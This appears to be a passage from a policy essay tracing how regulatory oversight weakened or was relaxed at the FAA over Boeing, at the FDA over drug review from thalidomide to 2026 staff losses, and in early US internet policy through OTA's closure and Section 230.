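The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the accident to work done over two days at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On September 18, 2023, workers opened the door plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, but they did not create the required record. Workers closed it the next day without four bolts that should have held it in place. None of the technicians who specialized in the task were working that day. Because there was no record of the work, no inspector checked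 it. The loose plug moved upward over many flights until it came off.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* named Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers as the probable cause of the accident. It named as a contributing cause the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning, which had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with its process for removing parts. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA."

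In November 2019, the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX, so its own staff must have cleared the Alaska plane before Boeing delivered it in October 2023. Delegating the final inspection was therefore not the problem. An independent inspector is of limited use at that stage if nobody has recorded that workers opened a panel weeks earlier.

### More than 300 audits

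The inspector general began auditing the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories in July 2022, well before the blowout, and published the findings in October 2024. FAA policy required 18 audits a year of Boeing and its suppliers combined, or 54 over fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and FAA inspectors carried out more than 300. The total is uninformative, as it was at ValuJet, because it does not show which of Boeing's 6,800 assembly processes the inspectors had examined.

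The FAA's database recorded a process only when an inspector found a violation there, so it did not show which processes had been inspected without one. Inspectors chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom visited outside the first shift, Monday to Friday, although Boeing did some jobs, such as pressurizing aircraft, only when fewer workers were around. Boeing had data showing which areas, workers and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most rework, but FAA inspectors did not request or review it when they rated the plant's risks.

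Inspectors also tended to treat the faults they found as isolated. Of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 plant, they classified only three as systemic. One of the supposedly isolated problems was in work instructions that Boeing used on every plane. The FAA did not require Boeing to find the root cause of problems classified as isolated. When Boeing did offer a cause, the FAA's standards could be low. At least three times, the agency accepted an explanation that blamed "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset" at a supplier.

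This approach could miss problems like those with the 787's fuselage. A manufacturer is supposed to check an early part from a new production process against every design requirement, and to repeat the check until a part passes. Only one of seven fuselage sections had a record of passing, and only that section had no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not attempt the check until it had made 533 sections. The FAA manager overseeing 787 production did not know that Boeing had been using sections that had never passed.

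Boeing itself disclosed about 63 percent of its nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance over the three years. Self-reporting is useful, and a company that reports more faults is not necessarily building worse planes. But self-reporting leaves the regulator dependent on what the company notices and chooses to report, and the FAA's own audits were too haphazard to check this well.

### The attempt to return authority in 2023

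The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 in February 2022 because of production defects, and by 2023 it was issuing all certificates for both the 787 and the 737 MAX. In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, FAA officials overseeing Boeing started a request to return this work to the company. The official who drafted the request told the auditors that the quality of Boeing's planes had steadily improved.

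The FAA's own data for the 737 showed issues increasing, which did not support a claim of steady improvement. The DOT Office of Inspector General fitted a trend line to the data and found that the average number of issues per inspection had grown by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more issues per plane over the period from December 2020 to July 2023. Part of that increase could reflect inspectors getting better at finding faults. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

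The managers behind the request also did not know that another part of the FAA was investigating allegations of pressure on Boeing's unit members. Such pressure was most likely at the final inspection, because it was the last step before Boeing could deliver the plane. When the auditors asked what criteria Boeing had to meet to get its authority back, the FAA said criteria existed but could not produce any.

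Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out. If they had, the FAA would have reduced its scrutiny while its measurements were getting worse. The officials' confidence in Boeing had grown without good evidence, while Boeing's public reputation was still poor after two crashes. The auditors recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for returning authority, and the FAA accepted this and their 15 other recommendations.

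### The return of authority in 2025 and 2026

The second time, the FAA delegated certification to Boeing in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to observe critical assembly stages, look for trends and check that mechanics were following the approved design. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all planes of both types. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months its inspectors and Boeing's had produced "comparable production quality findings."

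The FAA loosened its limits on production over the same period. After the blowout it had capped 737 MAX output at 38 planes a month. It allowed an increase in October 2025, as Yamat and Funk (2025) reported in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, and the new limit was 42. In May 2026 the agency backed a rise to 47, according to Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*. Boeing's next target is 52, its commercial airplane chief told Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*. The FAA did not rush to certify the MAX 10, the largest version, which it approved in October 2026. Boeing had once expected to deliver the first one in 2023, and OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) gives 2027 as the new date.

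FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Shepardson that Boeing was "doing much better" and that the goal was to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process," not to soften requirements. The FAA's best argument is that its inspectors are more useful on the factory floor than at the end of the line. The door plug passed a government inspection at the end, but an inspector on the floor might have noticed that workers were removing parts without recording it.

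The critics' case rests mostly on the earlier record. The House investigators thought delegation had a built-in conflict of interest, and a few good months cannot remove it. After the 2024 audit, Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, criticized how the FAA had classified "obviously systemic safety concerns" (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*). Because the FAA missed patterns in its own findings, it is not an ideal judge of when Boeing has reformed.

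The alternating weeks were still a real test. FAA managers had pointed out in the earlier audit that they could not tell whether Boeing had relieved the pressure on its unit members until those members were inspecting planes again. The trial let the FAA find out while it could still reverse course, and let it compare the members' results directly with those of its own inspectors. But the members knew about the comparison, so they may have been more careful than usual. Boeing was also building no more than about 42 planes a month, and pressure to sign off on a plane is likely to grow with the production rate. The FAA's announcement gives no defect counts and mentions no threshold set in advance, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

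Enforcement has not been very open either. In September 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Boeing had paid an FAA penalty for production and safety violations on the 737 without public disclosure.

### Missing records and a new audit

On November 2, 2026, the FAA ordered inspections of certain 787s because Boeing had no documents to confirm that workers had checked the sealant in a fuel tank. Bad sealant could allow a lightning strike to ignite the fuel. The order affects 60 planes registered in the United States, and the FAA estimates that the inspections will cost $2,890 per plane (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). As with the door plug, a missing record left nobody sure what had happened in the factory. The missing documents are weak evidence against the July decision, though, because the FAA says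 Boeing is carrying out the required checks on planes outside the order. The order also shows that the FAA was still acting on production faults after returning Boeing's authority.

Later that month the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The office had last audited the oversight of suppliers in 2008, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). When the new audit opened, Boeing was still struggling to raise production from 42 planes a month to 47 and was preparing to cut about 2,500 jobs. According to the German report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, the auditors will also examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing manufacturers' risks. That method matters to the July decision because inspectors who no longer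 issue certificates will help only if the FAA sends them where the risks are highest.

The FAA will also need enough inspectors. In March 2026 the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, Mitch Behm, told Congress that shortages made it difficult for the agency to complete all its required safety inspections (Behm 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). In the office that oversees United Airlines, a third of inspector positions were vacant. The vacancies show that the FAA has trouble filling such jobs, but they do not show a shortage of inspectors at Boeing, because the United office oversees an airline rather than a factory.

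### Decay or earned relaxation

FAA oversight atrophied in the certification of the MAX. The agency lost independence by relying on Boeing for basic facts about a new and dangerous system, though nobody had shown that the risk had fallen. The FAA had begun delegating work to manage its workload, and Boeing's influence made the loss of independence worse. Granting the August 2023 request would have weakened oversight further.

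The return of authority in 2026 looks mostly like a justified relaxation of oversight, at least for the final inspection. The FAA first ran a reversible trial of the same task, and it says the results were good. That evidence does not cover the delegated design work behind the MCAS failure. Boeing's unit never lost that authority, and the FAA renewed it for three years in May 2025. The evidence also does not show that the FAA has fixed the factory surveillance that failed before the door plug blew out. If inspectors move from the end of the line to the factory floor, oversight could become stronger. If their posts go unfilled, or they go back to choosing audits by habit, Boeing will have regained its authority without the closer surveillance that the FAA promised in exchange.

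## Prescription drugs: the FDA from thalidomide to the staff losses of 2025

Drug companies run the trials of their own products, much as Boeing tests its own planes, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never delegated the final review to them. Its own physicians and statisticians examine the trial data and decide whether a company may sell the drug. The arguments of the past fifty years have been about how long that review should take and how well the agency monitors drugs once patients are using them.

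### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, because no law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the FDA sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the bottles. The agency had legal grounds to seize them only because the label said "elixir," which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress passed a previously stalled bill that required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

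Thalidomide tested that law in September 1960, when an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it on such weak evidence, despite heavy pressure from the company. About a year later, foreign health officials linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies, and the cases eventually numbered in the thousands. The company had meanwhile distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 Americans without the FDA's knowledge, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, and the agency found 17 cases of birth defects in the United States.

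Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. It also ended the rule that an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The FDA later concluded that about a third of the new drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. The FDA says public confidence in medicines rose after the 1962 law, so in this field stricter oversight increased trust.

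### The drug lag and the user-fee law

By the 1970s, critics were accusing the FDA of too much caution. New medicines often reached British patients years before American ones, a gap critics called the "drug lag." An official who approves a harmful drug can expect headlines and a congressional hearing, but no one can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. The economist Mary Olson concludes that the agency's caution lengthened its reviews. Inspections have the opposite problem, because their costs are easier to see than their benefits.

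In the late 1980s, the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a drug application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). The FDA blamed a shortage of reviewers and estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million.

Since the 1950s, White House budget officials had wanted the FDA to charge companies for its reviews, and the agency had kept refusing. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* traces three decades of these refusals. The FDA argued that reviews protected the public, so the public should pay for them. John Gardner, the cabinet secretary responsible for the agency in the mid-1960s, called fees "a highly regressive tax on food and drugs" because companies would pass them on to patients. The companies also objected, because they expected the money to go to the Treasury rather than the FDA.

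The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 ended the stalemate with a deal. Companies paid a fee for each application, about $100,000 at first, and annual fees for each factory and each product on the market. The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and could collect them only if Congress kept the agency's ordinary funding at its earlier level, adjusted for inflation. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months, and on 90 percent of priority applications, for drugs that promised a major advance, within six. Congress renews the law every five years, and the 1997 renewal led to a ten-month deadline for standard drugs.

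The deadline is for a decision, so the FDA can meet it by rejecting a drug. The agency negotiates the goals with the industry, then sets them out in letters to Congress.

Reviews became much faster, as the Congressional Research Service's figures for median approval times show:

| Year of approval | Standard drugs (months) | Priority drugs (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 26.9 | 20.5 |
| 1997 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
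| 2000 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 2002 | 15.3 | 19.1 |
| 2006 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

The jump for priority drugs in 2002 is based on only 11 approvals. Median times can exceed the deadlines because a company may fix and resubmit an application that fails the first time.

The agency also came to depend on the fees. They made up 42.5 percent of the drug center's budget in 2006, according to the National Academies, and 52 percent of funding for the human drugs program in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. By 2014 they covered more than 60 percent of what the center spent on drug review (*Worst Pills, Best Pills*, 2014). These percentages have slightly different bases, but the trend is clearly upward.

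For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend any of this money on post-market surveillance, which means watching for harm after approval. From 2002 it could, but only for newly approved drugs and only for their first three years on sale. The agency's overall capacity rose after 1992, but the National Academies found that staff growth had gone largely toward shortening reviews and improving dealings with companies.

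### Did the deadlines let unsafe drugs through?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that reviewers were rushing to meet the deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, or were pulled from the market by their makers for safety reasons. The figure for the other drugs was 3 percent.

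A strength of the design is that it compares drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved after it. The later approvals did better, which difficulty alone can't explain. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, the later approvals should have done worse.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, called the gap between the two sets of data "considerable" and said the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many as well. The reanalysis covered approvals from 1993 to 2005, and its result was 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5 percent of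 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. One or two errors could not explain the difference, but with so few cases, a dispute over five warnings matters.

A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), later showed that the deadlines had changed the FDA's behavior. Before 1992, approvals did not cluster in the sixth month of a priority review. Afterward, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance dropped sharply once the deadline had passed. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a later black-box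 warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the final stage of a review, when the agency settles the wording of the label and the plans for managing a drug's risks, suffers most.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this data set also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. With corrected data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant effect. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had written the agency's 2008 letter, so neither side was neutral. The deadline effect remains plausible but unproven.

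Mary Olson studied whether faster review led to more harm, whether or not approval came at the deadline. She examined 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001 and the serious adverse reactions that doctors and patients reported in each drug's first two years. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reports of serious reactions and 11 percent more reported deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Such reports do not establish that the drug caused the harm. Olson also found that the fees had little association with reactions once she accounted for review speed, which counts against the simple theory that the industry's money bought lower standards.

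Faster approval also saves lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. They called that figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with stronger warnings.

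Patients as a group probably gained from faster reviews, even with a generous allowance for such harm, but the deadlines may still have been badly designed. The 2008 study proposed "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" (quoted in Psychiatric Times), which would keep most of the speed and remove the reason to rush. The FDA moved a little in this direction in the spring of 2008, when it relaxed its adherence to the review goals.

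### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

Vioxx was Merck's brand of rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes and can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx to avoid these side effects by blocking only one of the enzymes. Merck applied for approval in November 1998, and the FDA granted it in May 1999, just within the six-month deadline for priority review.

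Before the FDA approved Vioxx, research suggested that the drug reduced a substance that helps prevent blood clots without reducing another that promotes them. In theory, this could lead to heart attacks, but Merck's trials were too small and short to show whether it did.

The first strong evidence came in March 2000 from VIGOR, a trial in which Merck gave about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen. Vioxx halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. (Merck's journal article that November left out three of these heart attacks, which the company said had happened after a cutoff date.) Because no patients took a placebo, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them, although it would have had to prevent about 80 percent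 of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

Merck sent the FDA the main results in June 2000, including 17 of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients, and reported the other three that October. The agency's outside advisers discussed the findings in February 2001 and wanted doctors to be told about them. That September the agency sent Merck a formal warning letter for playing down the heart risk in its marketing. It also proposed putting the risk in the "Warnings" section of the label. Merck resisted, and when the text appeared in April 2002, two years after the trial results, it was in the less prominent "Precautions" section.

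In 2001, outside cardiologists called for a placebo trial designed to measure Vioxx's heart risk, which could have settled the question, but nobody ran one. The answer came instead from a Merck trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. In September 2004, that trial showed about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with Vioxx as with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

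That November, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death in the United States. His superiors disputed the estimate. He also said that the agency had left the country "virtually defenseless" against another Vioxx.

After approving a drug, the FDA could not order a company to change the label or run a new trial. It could ask, negotiate, or begin proceedings to take the drug off the market, a threat too drastic to be very credible while Vioxx was sparing some patients dangerous bleeding. But the agency could have pressed its case in public much sooner. Its structure made that less likely, because the office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do afterward, and Graham's safety office could only advise. Still, the right decision was less obvious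 than it can seem in hindsight. Even with all the evidence, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that Merck could bring Vioxx back with strong warnings.

The faster reviews did matter in this case, because at the typical pace of the late 1980s the FDA would still have been reviewing Vioxx when the VIGOR results arrived. When approval is faster, some risks emerge after a drug goes on sale instead of before, so faster approval is much safer if post-market surveillance grows to match. Between 1992 and 2002, the user-fee law funded faster reviews but prohibited the use of fees for post-market surveillance.

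### The powers Congress added in 2007

Congress used the 2007 renewal of the user-fee law to fill the gaps in oversight that Vioxx had exposed. The FDA gained the power to require studies after approval, order changes to safety labels, and impose conditions on a risky drug, such as special training for prescribers or a registry of patients. The law set aside $225 million in fees over five years for drug safety and removed the three-year limit on using fees to monitor a drug. It also required the FDA to build a system for searching large sets of medical records for signs of harm, so that the agency would rely less on doctors' reports.

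The agency used these powers, and at least once it was justified in relaxing restrictions, because it had new evidence about a drug's risk. In 2010 it sharply restricted Avandia, a diabetes drug that an analysis of earlier trials had linked to heart attacks. Outside experts then re-examined a large trial of the drug and found no clear increase in heart attacks, and the FDA began lifting the restrictions in 2013.

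A 2017 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that the FDA was doing too little to make companies complete the postmarketing studies it had ordered. The agency disputed this, Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA created another fast route, called accelerated approval, in 1992, largely because of AIDS. Activists had protested at its headquarters in 1988 that patients would die before ordinary trials could finish. Accelerated approval lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that they do.

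This worked very well for HIV drugs. The laboratory measures turned out to predict survival, and patients got effective treatment years earlier. The scheme's weak point is the confirmatory trial. Once a drug is on sale, a company has little to gain from a trial that might get the drug withdrawn, and patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to enroll and risk getting a placebo.

In September 2022, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department reported that confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Many of these approvals were recent and their trials were not yet due, but 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Even after a trial failed, withdrawing approval could take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the agency did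 not withdraw approval until April 2023 because the company contested the decision.

Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, made relying on a surrogate harder to defend. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. A later analysis with more data found that patients on a high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted against accepting the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain.

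The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which it had not asked the advisers to consider, and relied on the reduction in amyloid. Biogen had until about 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. Three advisers resigned, and a congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the company. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, refused to cover the drug outside clinical trials, so few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

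The approval had defenders, including patient groups that had campaigned hard for the drug. The disease was fatal, and no treatment slowed it. In 2023 the FDA fully approved lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, after a trial showed that it modestly slowed decline. The agency's guess about amyloid may therefore have been partly right, but it had lowered the standard of proof for all treatments of the disease before it had that evidence.

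In December 2022, thirty years after the government created accelerated approval, Congress tightened the rules because of the route's poor record on follow-up. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval when a trial fails or a company is too slow in carrying it out.

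### Staff, inspections and fast routes in 2026

In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration set out to eliminate 3,500 FDA jobs, and other employees left through early retirement. In November 2026, the agency still had more than 1,000 open positions, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). It also had no confirmed commissioner, because Marty Makary had resigned and the Senate had not yet voted on the president's nominee, Heidi Overton. The openings were partly a sign of recovery, since the agency was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions. But new reviewers need time to learn the work, and the number of vacancies does not measure how much experience the agency lost.

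The administration exempted inspectors from the cuts but dismissed more than half of the staff who booked their travel, so inspectors now arrange most of their own flights and hotels. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) reports that drug inspections have still not returned to their level before the pandemic. The decline began well before 2025. The agency pulled most inspectors out of the field in 2020 because of COVID-19, and many of them then retired or left. The Government Accountability Office found that the FDA inspected 36 percent fewer drug plants in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, and in 2024 the Associated Press counted nearly 2,000 plants overdue for a visit.

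Two other figures from 2026 could be mistaken for evidence about drugs. The fall of nearly 35 percent since 2019 that Perrone reports is for foreign food sites. The "more than 17,000" inspections in fiscal year 2025 that the FDA (2026) cites cover everything it regulates, including food and medical devices. In the same statement, the agency acknowledged that travel demands can limit the number of inspections and said it had set up a council to coordinate them across its divisions. It is also trying out one-day inspections. Former officials told Perrone that these can't replace traditional ones, which can take a week or more to document serious problems.

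In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve "national priorities," promising a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Companies submit manufacturing data and a draft label in advance, which saves some time without cutting scrutiny. The agency's leaders also proposed an easier route for treatments, mostly gene therapies, tailored to a handful of patients. Critics of the vouchers object that Congress never created them, and that the FDA's leaders choose the drugs partly for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as a company's willingness to lower prices or move production to the United States. If a ten-month limit could make reviewers rush, as the research on deadlines suggests, a two-month limit could do so more, especially with fewer experienced staff.

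In August 2026 the FDA approved a disputed cancer drug that it had twice rejected, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Such a reversal can result from better evidence or a change in leadership, and one case isn't enough to tell which is more common.

The original argument for faster review is weaker than it was in 1992. The industry's own trade group, BIO (2026), says the drug lag has been "substantially eliminated" and that the United States is now routinely among the first countries to approve new medicines. The user-fee law expires on September 30, 2027, so Congress will have to decide again what the agency should promise in return for the fees.

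### Trust, money, patients and politics

Trust in drugs explains little of this history. Backers of the 1992 law complained that people were dying without medicines, so supporting it didn't require believing that medicines had become safe. The AIDS activists who won accelerated approval had little trust in the FDA or the drug companies, but they accepted a larger risk because the alternative was death. According to the FDA's own history, the confidence that followed the 1962 law made the public react more quickly and strongly when a drug turned out to be dangerous.

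Trust may have mattered more among doctors and patients. Millions of people took Vioxx within a few years of its FDA approval, and most had only that approval to judge it by. Their reliance on the FDA made weak post-market surveillance more harmful, but did not cause it.

Industry money better explains the shape of the FDA after 1992. Companies paid for faster reviews and got them, but safety surveillance of drugs already on the market, which they had less reason to want, got no share of the fees for a decade. Some FDA medical officers told the advocacy group Public Citizen that standards had fallen, and the group called for better protection from pressure by the industry, Congress and senior FDA staff. This is insider testimony, but it came through a group that already opposed the industry's influence.

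The companies' gains alone don't show that they captured the FDA. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) built a mathematical model of a regulator that is neutral between companies and wants to protect its reputation for safety. Waiting gives this regulator more information about a drug but angers organized patients. In the model, large companies still tend to get quicker approvals, because the regulator has seen more of their products and is less uncertain about them. The first drugs for a disease also get through faster than later ones, even when the later ones are better, because patients press hardest when they have no treatment. Much of the usual evidence for capture would therefore look the same if the industry had no influence. The 1992 law fits this account fairly well, because patients and the FDA wanted faster reviews as much as the companies did.

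The approval of aducanumab is harder to attribute to one cause. Patients' demands for the drug were intense and sincere, but the FDA also worked unusually closely with Biogen, which gave the company a chance to influence how the agency interpreted the evidence.

The staff losses of 2025 had a political cause. The administration presented the job cuts as a way to shrink the bureaucracy and save money, and did not base them on evidence that drugs had become less dangerous. Plant inspections fell because of the pandemic and the departures that followed. Both are cases of atrophy, because the agency lost capacity with no matching fall in risk, but neither began because the public had stopped worrying about its medicines.

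## The internet: light rules from 1996 and the later return of regulation

Americans have never needed a regulator's approval to open a website or a social network, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a pill. This makes the internet an awkward test of whether scrutiny fades as trust grows, because there was little early scrutiny to fade. Congress, the courts and the White House settled on light rules between 1995 and 1997. Only about one in seven American adults was online in 1995, so most people had not yet had a chance to develop trust in the internet.

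### The closure of Congress's technology office

The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) looks more like decay than any other event of those years. Congress set up the office in 1972 for early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. One supporter complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in the executive agencies. OTA was a mild form of oversight, since it could examine a technology and report on it but couldn't give orders. It produced about 750 assessments and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

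That year a new Republican majority ended OTA's funding. Congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. Senator Connie Mack and other opponents said existing bodies such as the General Accounting Office could do OTA's work. Critics had also complained for years that its studies were slow and sometimes biased. John Gibbons, who had run OTA for 14 years, thought it lacked a constituency. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," he said in a press report reproduced in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

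Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) weakened oversight because Congress lost expertise, even though no technology had become safer. But trust in the internet did not cause the closure, and keeping OTA open might not have changed much online. Congress was free to ignore the office's reports, including one from 1994 on privacy and security in computer networks. The General Accounting Office slowly took over some of the work, completing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

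### The Communications Decency Act and Section 230

Congress did try to regulate the internet early, when it was worried about the technology rather than trusting it. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. In June 1997, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* but left the ban on obscene material in place.

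The Court had let the government regulate broadcasting more strictly than print, partly because frequencies were scarce and people could come across programs at home without seeking them out. It found that these conditions did not exist online, so speech there deserved full protection under the First Amendment. The law would have suppressed much that adults had a right to read, and Congress had held no hearings on the law's special problems. The justices also expected parents would soon have reasonably effective software for blocking what they didn't want their children to see.

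Section 230, another part of the same act, survived. Congress wrote it in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an online service. A New York court had treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because the company screened its message boards. A service that screened nothing was safer from lawsuits, so companies had a reason not to remove harmful material.

Section 230 removed that incentive with two protections. Online services could take down objectionable material in good faith without liability for the removal, and they could not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else had provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the second protection broadly. Kenneth Zeran had told America Online that anonymous posts were falsely linking him to offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. The court held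 that he could not sue the company over the posts even though the company had known about them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) sets out the shield's limits. The shield doesn't cover content a company creates itself or block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims. Congress narrowed it in 2018 for some cases involving sex trafficking. Still, several judges have said it now covers far more than Congress intended, and Rozenshtein (2023) also argues in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* that the dominant interpretations depart from the original aim.

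Lawsuits often reveal internal documents that no regulator has the power to demand. Section 230 blocked many suits at an early stage, which weakened this alternative just as the government was deciding not to create a regulator.

### The White House promise to reconsider

In December 1992, Vice President-elect Al Gore wanted the federal government to build the new high-speed networks and then hand them over to industry. *Present at the Creation* (Simon, 1998) calls the policy change that followed "an extraordinary turnabout." In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. President Clinton directed every agency to follow it and to encourage self-regulation (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

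Officials wrote that many businesses and consumers were "still wary" of doing business online, so public trust was not their reason for keeping rules light. They feared that governments would tax and license the internet before it could grow, and that rules written for one version of the technology would be outdated by the time they took effect. On privacy, they preferred industry codes but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if these did not work.

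The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 1,400 websites in 1998 and found that more than 85 percent collected personal information, while only 14 percent of commercial sites posted any information about how they used it. Congress passed a law that year to protect the data of children under 13. In 2000 the FTC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask for a general privacy law, but Congress didn't pass one, and the next year a new FTC chairman said that the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing laws instead. The White House had set no deadline or threshold for reevaluating self-regulation, so it continued by default.

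### The FTC as privacy regulator

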